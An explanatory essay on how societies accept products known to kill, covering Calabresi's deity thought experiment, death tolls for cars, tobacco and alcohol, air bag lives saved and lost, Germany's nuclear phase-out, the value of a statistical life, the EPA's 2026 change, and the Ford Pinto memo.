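# Accepting technologies that are known to kill: lives saved, lives lost, and the precedent of cars, tobacco, alcohol and medicines

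## What does it mean to accept a technology that is known to kill?

Some products, such as cars, tobacco, alcohol and medicines, remain legal even though their makers, their regulators and most of their users know that they will kill people, and roughly how many. A society that permits such a product accepts deaths in exchange for some mixture of mobility, pleasure, relief from illness and, in some cases, lives saved. Economists, regulators and moral philosophers have each developed ways to judge that trade. People who argue about newer technologies often cite these four products as evidence of how many deaths the public will accept.

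### Calabresi's gift

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi told a story about this trade to first-year students of torts, the branch of law that settles who pays for injuries. He printed it in his 1985 book *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law*, and Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* reproduces the passage. A deity offers the president a gift that would make life more pleasant. The students may imagine any gift they like, idealistic or greedy, as long as it does not save lives. In exchange, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random every year, and they will "die horrible deaths". The question shocks the students, and almost all of them refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the automobile, which he says kills some 55,000 people a year.

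That figure was probably a little high. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, counted 44,525 road deaths in 1975, the first year of the series in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The argument hardly depends on the difference, because on either number the students had turned down a bargain that would cause only a small fraction of the deaths caused by the one they were living with.

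The ban on life-saving gifts matters more. Without it, a student could accept the offer by asking for a cure for cancer and pointing out that more people would live than die. Calabresi adds in the book that he later drops the condition. In Reason's *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, a former student remembers a classroom version that kept it. An "Evil Genius" arrives before anyone has invented the car and offers all its advantages in exchange for 50,000 deaths a year. If society declines, it will organize itself around another form of transport. The class must also assume that cars do not save enough lives to make up for those they take. The student objected that real cars save lives as well as take them. The assumption rules out that objection, so the class has only convenience and pleasure to weigh against the deaths.

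Years later the same writer also faulted the story for putting the listener in the position of a central planner. In a country of 300 million, 50,000 deaths a year means an average yearly risk of one in 6,000, which many people might accept in order to use a car. Drivers can also cut their own risk by staying sober, slowing down and keeping off icy roads. The writer presents this as another way to look at the matter, without claiming it is a better one.

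This is an incomplete answer to Calabresi. If 300 million people each run a risk of one in 6,000, about 50,000 of them will die, so the individual risk and the death toll are two ways of stating the same facts. In the same population, the deity's thousand victims would mean a risk of one in 300,000. That is fifty times lower, so anyone who accepts the car because the individual risk is low has even more reason to accept the gift. The point about control is stronger, because drivers can reduce their risk by being careful, while nobody can do anything to avoid being one of the deity's victims.

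### The basic terms

On the day of the bargain, the deity's victims are statistical deaths, which means people can predict how many will die but not who. Once the deity has chosen, each becomes an identified victim, a known person. Road deaths also begin as statistical deaths and end with identified victims. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 7,770 deaths for the first quarter of 2026, 4.3 percent fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. In December 2025, a statistician could have forecast roughly that number without being able to name anyone who would die.

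Gross deaths are all the deaths a technology causes. Net deaths are the deaths that occur with the technology minus those that would occur in the same population without it. If a device kills 1,000 people a year and prevents 1,500 other deaths, its gross toll is 1,000 and its net toll is minus 500. The gross toll still matters to the people killed and their families. It is also the toll that coroners and reporters see, because the 1,500 people saved usually do not know that the device saved them.

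Estimating a technology's net deaths means comparing the world as it is with one where the technology is absent or its most likely substitute has taken its place. The choice between those two can change the answer. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines the share of a disease that alcohol causes as the share that would disappear if people stopped drinking, as Our World in Data's *Alcohol attributable fraction of mortality* (2026) explains. That calculation assumes that nothing replaces alcohol. If some drinkers would turn to other drugs, the true saving would be smaller or larger, depending on the drug. In his classroom version, Calabresi settles the problem by simply telling students that a society without cars will find another way to organise itself.

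A risk is voluntary when the person who bears it chose the activity, had a fair idea of the danger and could have declined without great hardship, and imposed when the person made no such choice. Most real risks lie somewhere between. Of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024, NHTSA lists 24,473 as occupants of vehicles, 6,228 as motorcyclists and 8,553 as people outside any motor vehicle, mostly pedestrians. The last group, more than a fifth of the total, bore a risk that other people's driving created. But the occupants include child passengers and sober drivers who died because someone else was drunk, and in much of the country an adult who declines to travel by car gives up a lot.

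Utilitarians judge a policy by the total welfare it produces, counting each person's welfare equally. They would accept the deity's gift if its benefits outweighed the harm of a thousand early deaths a year. Many philosophers deny that gains to some people can simply cancel the deaths of others.

### The death tolls of four legal products

People usually compare the death toll of a new product with those of cars, tobacco, alcohol and medicines, which are all legal. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) and WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) give the latest official figures for road deaths. Those for tobacco are in the U.S. Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* (2024) and WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). The American figure for alcohol comes from the CDC, the federal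 public health agency, and the world figure comes from WHO, as given in PAHO's *Over 3 million annual deaths due to alcohol and drug use* (2024).

| Product | Deaths a year, United States | Deaths a year, world | Who dies | What it gives in return | Does it also save lives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other motor vehicles | 36,640 in 2025, projected by NHTSA | 1.16 million in 2025, WHO | Users and bystanders; worldwide, more than half are on foot, bicycles or motorcycles | Mobility | Some, as when an ambulance arrives in time |
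| Tobacco | More than 490,000, U.S. Surgeon General | More than 7 million, WHO | Mostly users and former users; bystanders number over 19,000 in the US and 1.6 million worldwide | Pleasure, relief | No |
| Alcohol | About 178,000 in 2020–2021, CDC | 2.6 million in 2019, PAHO | Mostly drinkers; also passengers, pedestrians and others whom drinkers harm | Pleasure, company, relief | Doubtful; researchers dispute whether light drinking protects the heart |
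| Medicines | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Patients | Treatment and prevention of illness, relief of pain | Yes |

The table contains different kinds of numbers. Officials count crash deaths. NHTSA keeps a census of every crash on a public road that involves a motor vehicle and kills someone within 30 days, with a police report for each crash. NHTSA projected the 2025 figure of 36,640 from early notifications and monthly state counts, and expects to revise it slightly in early 2027. Counts also depend on which deaths they include. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, has a larger total because it includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths off public roads.

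World road deaths are less certain, because many countries keep poor records. WHO puts the toll at 1.16 million for 2025. Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths* reports that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, puts it at 1.34 million for 2023. WHO's own figures show the death rate falling by only 21 percent over the fourteen years to 2025, so two years of progress cannot explain much of the gap, and most of it must come from differences in method.

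A tobacco death is an estimate from the start. Smokers die of heart attacks and so do people who have never smoked, and a doctor who signs a smoker's death certificate usually cannot tell whether this particular heart attack would have happened anyway. Epidemiologists therefore work on whole populations. The method, which the U.S. Surgeon General's *Disparities in Smoking-Caused Disease Outcomes and Smoking-Attributable Mortality* (2024) sets out, needs the share of people who smoke now (Pc), the share who used to smoke (Pf), and the relative risk of death in each group (RRc and RRf), meaning how many times likelier its members are to die than people who never smoked. From these it forms

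x = Pc × (RRc − 1) + Pf × (RRf − 1)

and the share of deaths due to smoking is x ÷ (x + 1).

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 smoke, nobody has quit, and smokers die at three times the rate of non-smokers. Then x is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, and the share of deaths due to smoking is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, about 29 percent. Counting the deaths gives the same result. If one non-smoker in a hundred dies each year, 8 of the 800 non-smokers and 6 of the 200 smokers die, 14 in all. If nobody had ever smoked, 10 people would have died. Smoking therefore caused 4 of the 14 deaths, though no one can say which four of the six smokers died because of it.

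The weak point is the relative risk. The Surgeon General's analysts derived theirs from respondents to a national health survey between 1999 and 2014, matched to death records up to the end of 2015. If smokers also drink more or earn less than other people, and the analysis does not fully adjust for this, it will attribute some deaths to tobacco that had other causes. Other estimates are lower. Le, Méndez and Warner (2024), in *Are Cigarettes Still Claiming 480,000 American Lives Every Year?*, used a separate model and estimated about 450,000 deaths a year from first-hand smoke, reasonably close to the Surgeon General's 473,000 for the same category. US Tobacco Atlas' *The Health and Economic Burden of Tobacco Use* gives only about 360,370 for 2021. The gap between the highest and lowest of these totals is more than three times the whole American road toll, but even the lowest total is far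 higher than the number of people killed by cars.

A ban on cigarettes today would not prevent most of next year's tobacco deaths. The formula behind the tobacco figure compares smokers with people who never smoked, not with people who stop today. In the model of Le and colleagues, about 240,600 of the 450,000 people whom smoking killed in 2025 had already quit. Adult smoking in the United States has fallen by 40 percent since 2005–2009, but the model shows no steady decline in deaths until around 2030.

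Alcohol's death toll is partly counted and partly estimated. The CDC figure comes from *Deaths from Excessive Alcohol Use*, by Esser, Sherk and colleagues, who started from death certificates that gave any of 58 causes. Fifteen of those causes, such as alcoholic liver disease and alcohol poisoning, are wholly due to drinking and account for 29 percent of the total. The other 71 percent are estimated shares of deaths from causes such as cancer, stroke and falls. For most of the chronic diseases, the researchers used survey data on drinking, which they raised to match alcohol sales because people understate how much they drink.

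Esser and colleagues set out to measure excessive drinking, so for those chronic diseases they compared medium and heavy drinkers with light drinkers. WHO compares the world as it is with one in which nobody drinks, so the two alcohol figures in the table measure slightly different things. Both are also dated, since WHO's uses 2019 data and the American one covers the first two years of the pandemic, when deaths were 29 percent above the 2016–2017 level. KFF's *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use* (2026) gives a newer figure for the narrower category of "alcohol-induced" deaths. There were 46,756 in the United States in 2024, still about a fifth more than before the pandemic.

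The rows also can't safely be added together, because both include many deaths from alcohol-related crashes. NHTSA classes 11,904 road deaths in 2024, or 30 percent of the total, as involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and the CDC's alcohol total includes about 15,000 crash deaths a year.

A comparable death toll is hard even to define for medicines. Patients take a drug because they are ill, and when one dies, the illness is often as likely a cause as the drug. The total would also depend on whether it included overdoses, prescribing mistakes and misuse, or only reactions to the right drug at the right dose.

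### Four different bargains

The four products offer different benefits to weigh against the deaths they cause. Many medicines save lives, and the patient who takes the risk is normally the one who stands to benefit, although vaccines also protect people who never took them. A regulator can ask whether fewer people will die with a drug than without it, and for a drug against a deadly disease, that is nearly the only question.

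The main benefit of cars is mobility. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, with one death for every 91 million miles on NHTSA's figures, compared with one for every 30 million in 1975. Miles driven per death tripled over that period, while yearly deaths fell by less than a fifth. Some of those miles carried patients to hospital or food to people who needed it, and a full count of net deaths would have to credit them, though few people would say this is why they own a car.

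Tobacco and alcohol give pleasure and relief, but they save few lives, if any, so their net death toll is nearly the same as their gross toll. A defence of keeping them legal therefore has to rest on enjoyment, the freedom to take one's own risks, or the harm that a ban would do. The enjoyment is hard to assess, because part of what a cigarette gives an addicted smoker is relief from craving. WHO describes nicotine as highly addictive and reports that, across the countries surveyed, more than 60 percent of smokers intend to quit.

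Calabresi's condition that the gift must not save lives thus fits tobacco almost exactly, alcohol nearly as well, cars only roughly, and medicines not at all. Someone who defends a new technology by comparing it to cars is claiming that convenience can justify deaths. Comparing it to medicines instead means claiming that it saves more people than it kills, which requires evidence.

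## How are lives saved set against lives lost?

Saying that a technology saves more people than it kills means comparing the deaths it causes with the deaths it prevents, and nobody can observe the deaths it prevents.

### The calculation

The method is a single subtraction:

Net deaths = D₁ − D₀

D₁ is deaths with the technology and D₀ is deaths without it, so the technology saves lives on balance if D₁ − D₀ is negative. An analyst calculates this difference in five steps.

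1. Define the population and the period, for example everyone who rode in the front of an American car between 1987 and 2008.
2. Estimate D₁, usually from death records.
3. Estimate D₀, which means deciding what would have taken the technology's place and how many people would have died then.
4. Subtract D₀ from D₁.
5. State the uncertainty as a range. If the range includes zero, the evidence does not settle whether the technology saves lives or costs them.

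Net deaths are easier to calculate when researchers can study the deaths a technology causes (K) separately from the deaths it prevents (S). Because D₁ = D₀ + K − S, net deaths are K − S. The figures for the frontal air bag are calculated this way.

### The air bag

A frontal air bag has to inflate fast enough to catch an adult already moving forward in a crash. The force of that inflation can kill a person sitting too close.

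NHTSA estimates S from the air bag's effectiveness. Its analysts found that an air bag cuts a driver's risk of death by 11 percent across all crashes, as NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* explains. So for every 89 drivers who die in cars with air bags, about 100 would have died without them, and the bags have saved 11. To estimate K, the agency's investigators examined suspicious deaths crash by crash. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) gives both totals up to 1 January 2009.

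| | Lives saved | People killed by the bag | Saved for each person killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's bag | 23,127 | 100 (92 drivers, 8 children) | 231 |
| Passenger's bag | 5,117 | 196 (13 adults, 183 children) | 26 |
| Both | 28,244 | 296 | 95 |

NHTSA describes its figure of 28,244 lives saved by air bags as gross, meaning that it does not subtract the 296 deaths the bags caused. The net figure is 27,948 lives saved.

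Neither number is exact. The 296 is probably too low, because the investigators looked for deaths in minor to moderate crashes, which people normally survive. If a bag killed someone in a violent crash, that death would have been hard to tell apart from the others. The 28,244 depends on the 11 percent, and if the true effect were half as large, the bags would have saved only about 13,300 people. Even then, the bags would have to have killed dozens of times more people than the investigators found to have killed more than they saved.

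The choice of counterfactual matters more. NHTSA compares driving with air bags to driving without them, assuming the same seat belt use. About 16,900 of the people saved, or 60 percent, were not wearing a belt. A lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 percent, four times the effect of an air bag. If the alternative to air bags had been a law that got those people to wear belts, air bags would have saved far fewer additional lives.

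The total also obscures the fact that 191 of the 296 people killed were children. Of these, 29 were infants in rear-facing seats, which put the baby's head right next to the airbag. Most of the other children were unbelted or badly belted, and many slid forward when the driver braked just before the crash. Of the 105 adults, 39 were women no taller than 62 inches (157 cm), and short drivers tend to sit close to the wheel.

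Early passenger air bags seem to have been worse for children than no bag. In a 1996 evaluation, NHTSA reported that passenger bags saved people aged 13 and over, but that children up to 12 were more likely to die in cars with a passenger bag than in cars without one. The data were limited, and the agency called the result preliminary. It also found that drivers over 70 might be getting little or no benefit from air bags. By November 1996, NHTSA credited air bags with saving 1,664 people, only 164 of them passengers. According to the later confirmed count, air bags had killed 39 children by the end of December.

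Choosing between the airbag and no airbag at that point meant choosing between adults and children, but engineers removed most of that conflict by redesigning the bag. In March 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers certify their bags with a sled test instead of a crash into a barrier, which made it easier to sell gentler ones. Manufacturers took out some of the propellant, made some bags smaller and mounted others further from the occupant. Pressure in the new bags rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly. NHTSA later compared the two generations using crash data up to 2004. The risk of death in a frontal crash for a child in the front seat was 45 percent lower with the redesigned bags, and deaths that the bags themselves caused in low-speed crashes had fallen by 83 percent. The agency found no significant change in the risk of death for drivers and for passengers aged 13 and over.

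Parents changed their habits in the same years. In 1996, 78 percent of parents surveyed by a safety campaign thought the front seat of a car with a passenger air bag was safe for a child of eight or under. By 2002, only 18 percent did. NHTSA's crash data from three states show that the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001, while the share of 8- to 12-year-olds fell only from 39 to 35 percent. Deaths caused by air bags fell by about two-thirds among the youngest children but only a little among the oldest.

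This makes the effect of the new bags harder to measure. Passenger bags in 1997 models killed 0.234 children a year for every million vehicles on the road, and those in 1998 models killed 0.065, which is 72 percent fewer. But the 1998 cars went on sale after the warnings had begun, so the redesign doesn't account for the whole drop. The 45 percent figure is better evidence about the bags, because it covers only children who were still riding in front. Together, the new bags, moving children to the back seat and wider use of belts cut confirmed deaths from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008, even though far more cars had air bags by then.

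### Closing Germany's nuclear plants

Withdrawing a technology can also kill people if its replacement is more dangerous. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost at once and scheduled the rest for closure by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how the closures affected air pollution. D₁ is the number of deaths with the closures, and D₀ is the number if the reactors had kept running.

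Much else changed in the German power market over those years, including fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power, which made the effect of the closures hard to isolate. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, covering demand, weather, prices and power plant characteristics. They used it to predict how much electricity each plant would generate each hour with and without the closures. On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Plants burning hard coal generated 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants generated 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2.

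The three economists calculated how much more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot the extra fuel produced, then applied published estimates of the harm such pollution does around each plant. *The Unintended Consequences of Germany’s Nuclear Phase Out*, an infographic by the mechanical engineering society ASME, gives their estimates that power plant pollution killed about 8,550 people a year with the closures and would have killed about 7,410 without them. The difference, more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, is the paper's main result.

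Closing reactors also removes the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and his co-authors put a monetary value on this, and calculated that the benefits of closure would match the costs only if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident over 21 years. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50 percent chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors, so at average risk its own chance over the 21 years would have been about 1 percent or less. That is far below one in three, so their conclusion seems sound on this point.

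The number of deaths is much less certain. As a check, the economists repeated the estimate using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, and the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year. Since they valued each death equally in both versions, that implies about half as many deaths. They prefer the higher figure because the monitor method covers fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The journal version of the paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the total social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, while the working paper's central estimate was about $12 billion. Deaths still account for most of the total.

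A separate study gives some reason to think 1,100 is on the high side, at least for deaths inside Germany. In *Environmental Burden of Disease due to Emissions ...*, Liebig-Gonglach, Neunhäuserer and colleagues (2023) estimated that pollution from all the country's coal plants in 2015 led to the loss of about 14,300 years of life from fine particles and 19,400 from nitrogen dioxide. They warn against adding the two figures because they overlap. If each victim lost ten years, either figure would mean fewer than 2,000 deaths, compared with the 8,550 that Jarvis and his co-authors attribute to fossil-fuel plants. The comparison is rough, since Liebig-Gonglach and colleagues counted only selected diseases and only people in Germany.

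Other estimates are higher. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) puts the toll at 24,000 deaths by March 2026, or about 30 for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, compared with about 21 in the working paper. WePlanet assumes that coal, which is dirtier than gas and so causes more deaths, replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity until 2023, whereas Jarvis and his co-authors attribute about a third of the replacement to gas and imports.

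Some critics deny that coal replaced nuclear power. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) point out that German coal generation fell from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 241 in 2018, after a brief rise, and that growth in wind, solar and biomass more than made up for the lost nuclear output. This is true, but it doesn't show how much coal Germany would have burned if the reactors had stayed open. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains that the new wind and solar plants would have displaced far more coal if they had not first had to replace the reactors' output.

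Ramana and Delumeau make a better argument when they trace the growth of renewables to the phase-out law of 2002. If closing reactors caused Germany to build wind farms, it would have built fewer had it kept its reactors, and D₀ should be higher. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this by assuming that without the 2011 decision Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable power by 2017, based on the increase in the government's official target. This reduced their estimate of the damage from air pollution by about an eighth. The policy would have to have caused much more of the growth in renewables than they assumed to overturn the result.

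Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, complained to Grist that the study showed what everyone already knew, that coal does more harm than nuclear power. He thinks the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Jarvis replied that the debate had been about electricity prices and carbon, and that air pollution had been "a second order consideration at best".

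Later data show longer-run effects, though on carbon dioxide emissions rather than deaths. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a "synthetic Germany", an average of other European countries that kept their nuclear plants, weighted so that its emissions tracked Germany's before the closures. For about six years, the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic one. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had closed by 2023, mainly because Germany greatly expanded renewables.

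A researcher who looked only at 2023 might therefore conclude that the phase-out had done no harm, but any total that begins in 2011 still includes the people who died in the earlier years. The counterfactuals also differ. The synthetic Germany consists of countries that added renewables more slowly, while Jarvis and his co-authors keep Germany's own wind and solar plants in their model and add the reactors back. With both, Germany might have burned even less coal in 2023.

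### Deaths or years of life

Counting deaths gives a person of 90 the same weight as a child of five. The usual alternative is to count years of life lost, by multiplying the deaths in each age group by the remaining life expectancy at that age. The two measures can rank causes of death differently. According to NHTSA, strokes killed 137,119 Americans in 2006 and road crashes killed 43,664, but crashes accounted for more years of life lost, 1.76 million against 1.54 million. The average crash victim lost about 40 years and the average stroke victim about 11.

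The measures can also rank two designs of the same product differently. Suppose that a strong version of a safety device saves 100 people aged 80, who have eight years left on average, but kills 15 children, who would have lived another 70 years. A weaker version saves only 60 of the 80-year-olds and kills nobody.

| | Strong version | Gentle version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 | 60 |
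| Deaths caused | 15 | 0 |
| Net deaths | −85 | −60 |
| Life-years saved | 800 | 480 |
| Life-years lost | 1,050 | 0 |
| Net life-years lost | 250 | −480 |

The strong version is better if we count deaths, but if we count life-years it is worse than both the gentle version and no device at all. Real air bags have saved far more lives and life-years than they have taken. Even if everyone they killed had lost 75 years and everyone they saved had gained only ten, they would still have saved more than twelve times as many years as they took.

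People who favour life-years argue that technology can only postpone death, so the length of the postponement is what counts. Others object that people's claim to protection does not shrink as they age. In practice, the standard calculation can also exaggerate the years lost, because it gives every victim the average remaining life expectancy for their age, even if a pollutant mostly kills people who are already very ill.

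Neither measure counts harm short of death. Liebig-Gonglach and colleagues also use the disability-adjusted life-year, which adds years lived with an illness to the years lost through early death. It weights each year of illness by severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state comparable to death. The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, reverses the scale and counts health gained. A year in full health is worth 1, so a treatment that gives someone ten more years at a quality of 0.7 produces seven QALYs. This lets an analyst compare a drug that prolongs life with one that relieves pain. The weighting also means that saving someone with a permanent disability yields fewer QALYs than saving someone of the same age without one, which many people consider unjust.

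### Rates and behaviour

Changing the unit of risk can also reverse the answer. If a new kind of car halves the number of deaths per mile and people respond by driving three times as far, each person's yearly risk of dying on the road rises by half. A milder version of this has happened on American roads since 1975, as growth in driving cancelled most of the gain in safety per mile. Risk per mile is the right measure for somebody choosing how to make a particular journey, but a government deciding whether to permit the car needs the risk per person, because permitting the car also permits the additional driving. It should count the additional deaths before deciding whether the additional travel justifies some of them.

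Studies of a device often miss such responses. NHTSA's 11 percent describes a driver's chance of dying in a crash, so it would not show whether people with air bags drove less carefully and crashed more often. Higher prices can also change behaviour. Jarvis and his co-authors cite work by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi on Japan, which also closed reactors after Fukushima. Electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and deaths rose substantially in very cold weather. The main German estimate assumes that electricity demand stayed the same, so it would leave out any such deaths.

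## How do regulators put a value on a death, and when do they refuse to?

A highway department deciding whether to spend $20 million on crash barriers has to weigh deaths against money, and a legislature deciding whether to let people drive faster has to weigh them against time. Comparing the deaths a technology causes with the deaths it prevents can't settle these decisions. Many regulators make them by putting a monetary value on each death prevented. Some laws instead set a limit on the risk, or require an industry to take every precaution it can manage.

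### The value of a statistical life

The price comes from what people would pay to make a small risk smaller. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Their value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million. In general,

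VSL = what each person would pay ÷ the cut in each person's risk

which here is $100 ÷ 0.00001. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $10 million. The economists who wrote Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* stress that the figure is not the value of a human life. It is a rate of exchange for small risks, and it can't be stretched to large ones. At the same rate, escaping a one-in-two chance of death would cost $5 million, which few of the 100,000 would have.

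Economists estimate the rate at which people trade money for risk of death from surveys or from people's choices, usually their choice of job. If workers in a dangerous trade earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in a safer one, and their yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher, they are accepting $10 million for each expected death. The method assumes that they know the risk and could have taken the safer job. It may also give too low a figure for the public, since people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous work. Surveys can include everyone else. They ask what people would pay for a stated cut in risk, but tiny probabilities are hard to picture and respondents spend no real money.

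The law professor David Driesen writes in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011) that wage studies produce a wide range of values and that the choice among them is controversial. Resources for the Future replies that economists have worked on the problem for five decades, and cites an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries.

American transport officials currently value preventing one death at $14.2 million, the figure given in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026. It was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has raised it almost every year since to keep up with prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, a $20 million barrier is worth building if it would prevent two deaths over its lifetime. If it would prevent only one, it is worth building only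 if it also prevents enough injuries and damage to make up the difference.

### Air pollution and the EPA

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on the deaths that its clean air rules would prevent. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) traces the change to an analysis that the agency released on 12 January with a rule on combustion turbines. The rule weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines that burn fossil fuels, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the agency put the cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year and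 gave no dollar figure for health.

The change applies to much more than turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email telling staff to put the same language into the analysis of every new proposal from the agency's air office, including the planned repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

Most of the estimated benefits of these rules come from preventing deaths. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the new standard would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. At $10 million each, preventing 4,500 deaths is worth $45 billion.

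The EPA mainly argues that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", particularly now that emissions have fallen and the effects of what remains are harder to measure. It also questions whether anyone can reliably estimate the benefits of cutting pollution below the national standards. And it objects that most of the benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants came from reducing particles and ozone. Business groups had long made that complaint, the lawyer Jeff Holmstead of Bracewell (2026) told The New York Times. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) denied that leaving out a dollar value means ignoring the effect on health. The agency says it will resume assigning dollar values once its models meet "rigorous" standards.

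Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, called ignoring public health benefits "anathema to the very mission of EPA", in a remark reprinted in Gizmodo's *EPA Will No Longer Factor Health Costs Into Rules*. Resources for the Future answers the agency point by point. The EPA has published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, and outside scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed its methods. Its turbine analysis spends six lines on the uncertainty in the costs but still reports them in dollars. The national standards don't mark a level below which particles are harmless, and the EPA itself wrote in 2024 that studies continue to show no threshold. On benefits from other pollutants, the economists point to the 55 mph speed limit, which Congress set in 1974 to save fuel. The limit also reduced road deaths, and it would be odd to leave that benefit out of an assessment.

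The agency has a point about low concentrations. It had warned in earlier analyses that the estimates grow less certain when pollution is well below the average levels in the underlying studies. But that is a reason to publish a wider range. With no figure at all, a reader can't tell a rule that would save two lives a year from one that would save two thousand. The number matters even for a small rule. At the transport department's price, preventing two deaths a year would be worth more than the whole $22.6 million cost that the EPA reported for the turbines.

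The missing figures will not always change what the law requires. Driesen notes that the Supreme Court has told the EPA to set national air quality standards without regard to cost. The dollar value placed on a death helps the public judge those standards, but it isn't a legal ground for setting them.

### What states accepted for a higher speed limit

In 1987 the federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and many did. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) uses that political decision, instead of wages, to estimate a price for a life.

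Under the higher limit, speeds rose by about 4 percent, or 2.5 miles an hour, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35 percent. In the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data, travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At those speeds, going 2.5 miles an hour faster saves about two seconds a mile, so this amounts to one more death for every 200 million miles or so. The economists valued the time at the average hourly wage, which works out at a little over $12 in 1997 dollars:

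125,000 hours × $12.32 = $1.54 million for each life lost

A state that accepted this exchange can't have valued a life at more than $1.54 million, or it would have kept the old limit. That upper bound has a sampling error of about a third. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also built a model to estimate the value itself, using differences between states in how likely they were to raise the limit. Its estimates were mostly lower, but very imprecise.

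Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the bound would be about $3 million today, less than a quarter of the value the transport department uses. The exchange also looks poor when measured in time, because the 125,000 hours saved equal about 14 years, while the average American killed in a crash loses about 40 years of life.

The calculation assumes that the states knew how many extra deaths to expect. If legislators in 1987 expected only a tenth as many, they thought they were saving $15.4 million of time per death, and the low figure reflects a bad forecast. The calculation also values an hour on the road at an hour's wages. At half the wage, the bound falls to $770,000. And it treats the vote as a trade of time against lives, although legislators may have had other motives. Speeds rose by 2.5 miles an hour, or 4 percent, which implies that traffic was already averaging more than 60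 under the old limit, so some legislators may have wanted a law that drivers would obey. Even a well-informed legislature was choosing for everyone on the road, including people who would have preferred a slower, safer trip.

### The Pinto memo

The best-known attempt to price deaths is a Ford memorandum that people usually describe wrongly. In 1973 Ford's safety engineers prepared a cost-benefit analysis to support the company's objection to stricter federal rules on fuel systems. They were writing for NHTSA and used values for deaths and injuries that came from the agency's own work of the year before. The analysis concerned fuel leaking from vehicles that roll over. Mother Jones (1977) printed the figures:

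| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137 million |

The 12.5 million vehicles were 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, covering every manufacturer's American sales.

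The Pinto was a small Ford whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) gave the analysis as Ford's reason for waiting eight years to make cheap improvements to the car. But the engineers were not studying rear-end collisions or calculating the cost of fixing the Pinto, and the heading of the table that the magazine printed refers to the "Static Rollover Test". A later account, Dummies' *True Conspiracy*, turns the analysis's 11 million cars into "11 million Pintos" and multiplies them by $11 to get the price of a recall, although Mother Jones had counted only a little over two million Pintos on the road.

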